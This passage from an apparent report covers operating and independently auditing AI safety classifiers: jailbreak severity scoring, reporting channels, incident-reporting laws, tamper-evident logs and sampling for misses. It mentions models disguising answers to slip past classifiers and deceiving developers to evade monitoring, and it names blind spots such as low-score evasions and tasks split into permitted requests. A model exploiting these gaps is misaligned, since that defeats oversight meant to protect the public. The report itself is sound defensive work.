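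Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, apologised, and GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes him as saying that everyone affected had their accounts back. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that a user-added note under Discord's post disputed this. Discord's explanation is otherwise a fairly good public incident report because it gives the cause, the dates and the number of accounts. But it omits the total number of flags that reviewers cleared, so outsiders can't work out how often the matching itself goes wrong.

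### Scoring a reported jailbreak

Much of the dispute in June was about severity, which people had no agreed way to measure. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: Informational (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

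Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. It is measured against experts' needs as well as novices'.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
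- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

In a hypothetical case, a trusted tester works for months and finds a prompt that makes a model reveal one critical, previously unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of servers. The tester tells only the developer.

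| Axis | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level result with severe consequences | 4 |
| Breadth | Works for a single vulnerability | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | Works on the first or second try, but the attacker must adapt the result | 3 |
| Discoverability | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | 0 |
| Total | | 7 |

Suppose that a total of 7 corresponds to Medium (CJS-2). The assessors may still raise the level to High or Critical because the case involves a new and critical flaw in widely used software, which Anthropic's draft gives as a reason for doing so. They can't lower it to Low on the grounds that the tester is trustworthy. If every security scanner detects the flaw a year later, a new assessment would give a capability gain of zero and a level of CJS-0, even though the model's behavior would be the same.

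Because the scores are added up, a broad, easy and widely known technique with a small capability gain can get a higher total than a hidden one with a very large gain, so the scale depends on assessors using their power to raise the level. The floor stops a developer from lowering an inconvenient result afterwards, but the developer can still choose low scores on each axis. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers have a reason to do this, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Both writers want independent experts to hear appeals and companies to publish how often managers overrule those experts. Gleave runs FAR.AI, one of the organisations that tested Anthropic's classifiers, so he has direct experience of such disputes and an interest in more outside testing.

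CNAS also proposes four axes, which only partly match Anthropic's.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the result? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| For how many kinds of request does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people could obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much skill does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
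| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

The invented case would rate low on universality and diffusion and high on unlocks. It would also rate low on depth if the prompt worked only in a single exchange. CNAS has no formula for combining these ratings, so officials would have to weigh them. The CNAS scheme covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and it includes possible responses, from patching a single jailbreak to restricting access to verified users or withdrawing the model.

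Both schemes should include depth, because a jailbreak that works in short conversations can quickly be extended to agents. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the British government's testers developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days.

Neither scheme would have settled the argument in June, because the two sides disagreed about whether other public models could do everything the Amazon report described. If those models could, the bypass added almost no capability and rated CJS-0; if not, it rated higher. The two sides therefore needed a shared set of tests as well as a shared scale. CNAS suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) run a standing process that reproduces each reported jailbreak and tries it on many companies' models before anyone decides on a response.

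### Who does the work

A classifier service needs five roles, though in a small company one person may fill several of them.

| Role | What this person decides | When they are available |
|---|---|---|
| Service owner | Targets, releases, and the balance between misses and false positives | Working hours, and by phone for serious incidents |
| On-call engineer | How to restore verdicts, and whether to make the failure rule stricter | Always |
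| Policy specialist | Whether content breaks the rules, and how severe a jailbreak is | Working hours, and by phone |
| Labelling staff | Whether each sampled flag was right, and whether to clear an account | Working hours, with extra shifts during a surge |
| Person entitled to disable the product | Whether to switch off a category, a feature or everything | Always, with a named deputy |

The model monthly report needs 1,000 labels and a second opinion on 200 of them. At two minutes each, this labelling takes 40 hours a month, or about a quarter of one person's job. Incidents take more time. If a fault like Discord's produced 130 wrongful bans a day, reviewing them at the same rate would take over four hours a day.

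If the company is large enough, the person who can disable the product should not also be responsible for its revenue. This person's authority should be in writing and should cover steps short of a full shutdown, since someone who can only turn off the whole product will hesitate longer. Officials and major customers also need to know how to reach this person at any hour, because Anthropic's experience in June suggests that a call with a deadline may come on a Thursday night.

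Anthropic reported that in the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. It did not give the number, so readers cannot tell whether it added five people or fifty. Staff moved this way may also return to their old teams after a launch, when the first outside attacks arrive.

### One rota or two

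Someone has to be reachable at any hour for both outages and misuse. It makes sense to use a single rota, because an attacker may cause both at once by flooding the classifier to exploit a product that fails open. With separate rotas, an engineer who sees only timeouts and an analyst who sees only a rise in forbidden requests could spend an hour on the same attack without knowing it. A single rota is also cheaper. If each person is on call one week in six, it needs six people instead of the twelve needed for two.

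Handling outages and handling jailbreak reports require different skills. An outage sets off an automatic alert, and the engineer can tell from a graph whether the fix worked. A jailbreak report is usually a message from a stranger, and someone has to reproduce the jailbreak and decide whether the answer would help an attacker. Few engineers can judge whether a paragraph about a toxin is dangerous. People who spend most of their time restoring services may also be tempted to get the product running again by letting unchecked requests through, which is one reason loosening a failure rule should require two people.

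Staffing also depends on the number of reports. If an open reporting channel receives 200 submissions a week, most of them worthless, and each takes 15 minutes to assess, the work takes 50 hours a week. That is more than one full-time job, and an on-call engineer can't do it between alerts.

A workable compromise for the invented chat product is one rota of engineers who receive every alert and urgent report, with a policy specialist and outside experts on call to support them. The engineer on duty checks only whether a report is specific enough to test and concerns a dangerous category, and doesn't have to judge the harm. If so, the engineer makes the classifier stricter for that category and calls the specialist. If the specialist can't determine the severity within four hours, the team treats the jailbreak as one severity level above its best guess until it knows more. This will sometimes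 inconvenience users unnecessarily, but it keeps disagreements about severity from delaying the first response.

A company whose models have dangerous capabilities and many outside testers will need people who only read reports. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. This takes more people than an on-call rota because somebody must always be awake and reading. Filling one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or at least five once they take holidays.

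Anthropic also promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. The promise takes effect "upon confirmation of severity", so a report that arrives at night will wait until morning unless the people on duty have the skill and authority to confirm how severe the jailbreak is.

### Reports from outside

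Round-the-clock staff can't act on jailbreaks that researchers have no way to report. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of frontier models with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which give researchers no way to describe a method and no acknowledgement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automatic reply.

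Even the established routes for reporting weaknesses have restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bounty programmes, which pay for discoveries. Researchers must first be admitted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can remain in force after the company has fixed the problem. The agreements also leave it unclear whether researchers may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

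Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic was more open about cyberattacks than about weapons because of pressure after the June suspension rather than any difference in risk. This is plausible, but keeping weapons reports more private also has a safety benefit, since someone could use a published method before every company has blocked it.

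One proposal is for an independent clearing house that would take reports of flaws in AI systems, grade them by one standard, notify every affected company at once and allow publication after a limited period. The CERT Coordination Center, based at the Software Engineering Institute, has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process. FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to respond.

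A classifier team needs at least a public address for reports, a person who acknowledges each report within a day, and written rules on what researchers may publish and when. The team should also protect researchers who test the product in good faith, because looking for harmful answers normally breaks a company's terms of use.

### Legal duties to report

Three laws on advanced AI require some developers to report safety incidents. None appears to make a classifier failure reportable in itself. Whether a failure must be reported depends mainly on the harm that follows.

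| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |

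California's SB 53 applies to "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a realized catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A request that the classifier missed would count if it helped someone carry out an attack on that scale, but an outage during which nobody came to harm would not. Even without injury, the law covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test to get around controls or monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that disguised its answers to get them past a classifier might qualify. New York's law largely follows California's approach but has a shorter reporting deadline.

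The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death could therefore qualify, and a classifier's miss could be an indirect cause. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets deadlines for a first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

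Based on what is public, the June bypass probably wouldn't have met any of these definitions, since nobody has shown that it led to injury or damage. The US government acted under export law instead. Discord doesn't develop frontier models, so neither state law would cover its bans. Anthropic has separately promised to notify the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing, but set no deadline.

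California's reporting deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident, and the shortest is 24 hours. The incident log should therefore record when each person learned of the problem, and the on-call engineer needs to be able to phone a lawyer at weekends.

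## Making the classifier open to independent audit

Reporting laws apply only after something has gone badly wrong. Otherwise, customers and officials have to rely on the company's own figures for how well its classifier works. An audit is a way to check those figures.

### What makes a check an audit

Here, an audit of a safety classifier means testing a company's stated claims against evidence that the company did not select, though people sometimes use the word for other kinds of check. Without a stated claim, the auditor has nothing to disprove, and a company that selects the evidence can leave out weeks when the classifier performed badly.

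| Activity | What it finds out | Who chooses the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The score on a fixed set of questions | Whoever wrote the questions |
| Red-team exercise | Whether skilled attackers can get past the safeguards in the time they have | The attackers |
| Company's own report | Whatever the company decides to measure | The company |
| Audit | Whether the company's claims were true over a stated period | The auditor |

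A company can test its classifier carefully and still leave most of the service unchecked. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing with a given input. Engineers who test a classifier this way send every case to it, so the test wouldn't detect 100,000 real requests that bypassed it. A red-team exercise measures how well the safeguards resist attack during the exercise, but not whether they were running three months earlier.

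An auditor could test these claims about the invented chat product:

| Claim | How the auditor tests it |
|---|---|
| Coverage was 98.7% in October | Match the decision log against a separate count of requests |
| 99% of input verdicts arrived within 300 ms | Recalculate the share from the raw times, and send timed requests at the busiest hour |
| There were 31 false positives per 100,000 checked requests | Draw a new random sample of flags and label it by the policy in force |
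| The classifier misses 5% of harmful requests | Send harmful cases that the developers have never seen, and sample allowed traffic |
| The product fails closed | Disconnect the classifier in a test copy, then check what happened in real outages |
| Version 14 made every decision from 3 to 20 October | Replay logged requests on the archived version and compare the scores |

Billing records are a useful second source for checking coverage because the company has a financial reason to keep them complete, though they may leave out free users. To check the failure rule, the auditor can search the log for requests that were answered without a complete verdict. In the invented month, the product sent the classifier 30,000 requests that did not get a complete verdict. If the product always fails closed, none of them should have received an answer.

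### The evidence a team has to keep

The decision log is normally on the company's own machines, where staff could edit it. A hash function makes such edits detectable. It turns any data into a short code, and even a tiny change in the data produces a completely different code. The logging software can link the entries by using each code to calculate the next:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, entry_i is a log entry and h_i is its code. Editing an entry changes its code and every later one. The company could still recalculate the chain after an edit, so it should send the latest code to an outside party every hour. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the code is only 32 bytes long and doesn't reveal anything about users. If anyone later edited an entry covered by that code, the recalculated code wouldn't match the outside party's copy.

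The chain can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that every request received an entry. The auditor still needs the separate count to check for missing entries.

Each log entry should contain the request's ID, the times of the request and the verdict, the classifier's version number, the threshold, the score, the action, and whether the user received an answer. The company can store the text of the request elsewhere and log only a hash calculated from the text and a secret random value. It can then delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain. The random value stops anyone who guesses a short message from checking the guess against the log.

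To replay past verdicts, the team has to archive everything the version number covers. For a probe, that includes the guarded model.

Verdicts alone are weak evidence of which version was running, because every version allows nearly all traffic. In the invented shadow run, two versions disagreed on 420 of about 2.3 million requests, so a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about 0.2 disagreements on average. Scores are more informative because they usually differ between versions even when the verdict is the same. They can differ slightly when the same version runs on another chip, so the auditor should replay some requests twice to measure normal variation.

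The auditor needs the full policy in force on each date the audit covers, including any unpublished rules. Without it, the auditor can't tell a classifier error from a margin block.

With direct access to the classifier, an auditor can send it thousands of cases and record every score without interference from the guarded model's refusals. Access to the whole product lets the auditor find faults in the software that acts on the classifier's flags.

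The company should deposit the log's latest code before the auditor picks request IDs at random. The company must then supply the request for every ID picked, and the auditor reports any that it can't supply.

Auditors may at first receive incomplete evidence. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, recently investigated at OpenAI how AI agents running on its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. A numbered, linked log would have made missing entries easier to spot at the start.

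### Sampling allowed traffic for misses

The miss rate is the hardest claim to audit because a random sample of allowed traffic would contain few misses or none. In the invented month, the classifier allowed 9,865,000 requests.

The auditor can make the sample more useful by dividing the allowed requests into bands by score. With a threshold of 0.5, a request that scored 0.45 is much more likely to be a miss than one that scored 0.02, so the auditor reads a larger share of the higher bands. Reweighting then corrects for the unequal shares. For each band:

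estimated misses = requests in the band × (misses in the sample ÷ requests in the sample)

| Score | Allowed requests | Requests read | Requests represented by each one read | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 60,000 | 1,500 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Below 0.20 | 9,800,000 | 500 | 19,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,865,000 | 3,000 | | 46 | 440 |

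Without the sampling weights, 46 misses in 3,000 requests would give an estimate of about 151,000 misses for the month, which is too high because borderline requests make up a much larger share of the sample than of the month's traffic.

The result can be compared with the company's claim. In the monthly report, 38.5% of sampled flags were correct under the policy, so the classifier caught about 1,925 forbidden requests. Adding the estimated 440 misses gives:

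440 ÷ (440 + 1,925) ≈ 19%

The 95% interval for misses in the top two bands is about 240 to 640, or a miss rate of 11% to 25%. The company's reported rate of 5% may be accurate for the 300 known harmful cases it was based on, but it is misleading about real traffic. The auditor's 3,000 labels would take about 100 hours at two minutes each.

Finding no misses in 500 requests from the bottom band is only weak evidence that the band contains few. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 0.6%, or 58,800 misses across the band. If the auditor read 100,000 requests from the band and found no misses, the upper bound would fall to 294, but the work would take more than 3,300 hours.

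Successful jailbreaks may well be in the bottom band, because an attack that completely evades detection gets a low score. The sample is therefore best at finding requests that the classifier almost flagged, and may contain none of the most serious misses. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a disguised request, or one harmless-looking part of a larger attack. Requests that were never sent to the classifier have no score, so they won't appear in any band.

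A second classifier of a different design can flag suspicious requests in the bottom band for the auditor to sample more often. The auditor has to know each request's chance of selection, or the weights will be wrong. The auditor can also send new harmful requests from ordinary-looking accounts and count how many get through. In Anthropic's two-stage design, about 94.5% of traffic has only a probe score, so the auditor would need separate bands for the requests that reached the second classifier.

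### What outside testers have done

No outside organisation appears to have published an audit of a safety classifier in this sense. Government testers have had much of the necessary access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the two bodies:

- early versions of its classifiers, before release
- models in several configurations, from no safeguards to full safeguards
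- documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and the detailed content rules
- direct access to classifier scores

The testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic says it fixed several of them, and that one finding led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single fault. These exercises were red-teaming with unusually good access. They probably revealed more about serious misses than an audit of the logs would have, but the testers did not check the company's figures for coverage or false positives.

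CAISI also tested Fable 5's earlier and revised safeguards, but Anthropic reported CAISI's favourable verdict without giving the number of attempts or the success rate. In the same post, Anthropic promised to give selected government bodies early access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test both.

Such access depends on the company's goodwill. A headline and summary carried by ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* say that Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

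METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to audits because they start from written claims. To review a 2025 pilot report, METR used internal documents, written answers, interviews with staff and its own earlier measurements of Claude models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also drew on five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic supplied the nonpublic evidence for both reviews, so METR could check it for contradictions but had limited means of finding out what was missing. The second review concerned the automation of AI research, and neither review audited the classifiers.

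### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic began arranging for outside evaluators to work inside the company. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The scope includes evaluating and attacking models, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and "testing model safeguards". Anthropic calls its classifiers safeguards elsewhere, so the scope very probably includes them, but the description doesn't mention them or specify whether evaluators may inspect logs or replay old versions. The two companies were still working out many of the details.

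The terms for METR are clearer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

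Excluding customer data seriously limits a classifier audit. METR could examine version records, response times and the failure rule, and it might be able to check coverage if request IDs don't count as customer data. It could not label a random sample of real flags or search allowed traffic for misses, so both error rates would still depend on the company's own labels. The restriction on architecture could also make it harder to examine a probe.

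Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026) adds that METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

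### What laws and accords require

| Measure | What it provides for | Whether it reaches a single classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of each large frontier developer, from 2028 | Through the developer's safety framework |
| California SB 813 | A state system for designating organisations that assess AI | Possibly, if an assessment covers safeguards |
| California AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors, with standards for their conduct | No, since it regulates the auditors |
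| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Indirectly, as one of a model's safety measures |
| White House accord | Outside assessment of a company's controls | Probably, by its wording, but the accord is voluntary |

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement. Under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026). They must also hire a third party to audit their compliance each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the results. The frontier AI laws of California and New York do not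 require an audit.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists mitigations (measures that reduce a risk) among the subjects a developer's framework must address. A classifier that screens for biological weapons would be one. An auditor could test a promise that the classifier would check 99.9% of biology requests before release, but would find little to test in a promise of "appropriate safeguards". The audit requirement therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Developers may also revise their frameworks, but they have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party Audits* (2026).

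California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, SB 813 aims to create an independent way to evaluate whether safeguards "perform as intended". Those safeguards could include a classifier. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a register and sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Both laws appear to regulate assessors without requiring developers to hire them.

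Companies that sign the voluntary EU code agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models with systemic risk, unless a model is about as safe as an earlier one or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The code lists filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure, but does not call for a separate audit of the filter.

The wording of the White House accord comes closest to describing a component audit. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the commitment to have outsiders assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A safety classifier is both a control and a means of detection. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so a company could satisfy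 it with a few interviews.

### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

Users have not agreed to let an outside auditor read their conversations, and some business customers' contracts forbid the company from storing their text at all. An auditor can still check coverage, latency and the failure rule using only IDs, times and actions. Where the company does store text, the auditor's reviewers can read it on the company's machines, with names removed, and take away only their labels and totals.

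Traffic that the company is not allowed to store is harder to audit. The auditor could supply a labelling program that runs while the text is still in memory and outputs only counts. This would need the customer's consent, and the program would make mistakes that nobody could check later. If no such program is used, the error rates should be published with the share of traffic they leave out.

Even ordinary storage limits would keep a yearly auditor from reading most requests. Under Anthropic's 30-day limit, only about 8% of the year's requests would be available. Drawing and labelling a small sample every month would solve this without storing requests for longer.

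### Disclosure that helps attackers

A full audit report could show attackers which requests get past the classifier. The auditor should therefore publish the rates, sample sizes and methods, but give examples of these requests only to the company and the government until the company has fixed the faults. The public would have to trust the auditor's account of evidence it can't see. Anthropic makes a similar compromise when it offers evaluators deep access in place of full public disclosure.

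Attackers also target auditors. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An archive of classifier weights and successful jailbreaks would be much more valuable to attackers, so it should stay on the company's machines, and the auditor should work on it there.

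### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, though it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, which announced a joint business group in December 2025 and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

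AI researchers wrote in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate, and Accenture does not seem to meet that condition. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

An evaluator that the company doesn't pay still faces some pressure, because it depends on the company for access. METR and Redwood acknowledged that, when drafting and redacting the OpenAI report, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and said the edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

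It would be better if a regulator chose the auditor, paid it from a fund that all developers contribute to, and guaranteed it access for a fixed number of years. Illinois's conflict-of-interest rules are a step in this direction, but the developer still hires the auditor.

### Failures outside the classifier

A classifier can pass its audit even when the product that uses it fails. For example, an audit of Discord's matching software alone would not have found the bug that kept cleared users banned. The auditor should therefore trace some of the sampled flags through to what happened to the user.

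Following individual flags doesn't reveal failures in which every individual verdict is correct, as when Trajectory Labs split a hacking task into permitted requests. Finding these failures requires people who try to complete a whole harmful task, so a company needs red-team exercises as well as audits.
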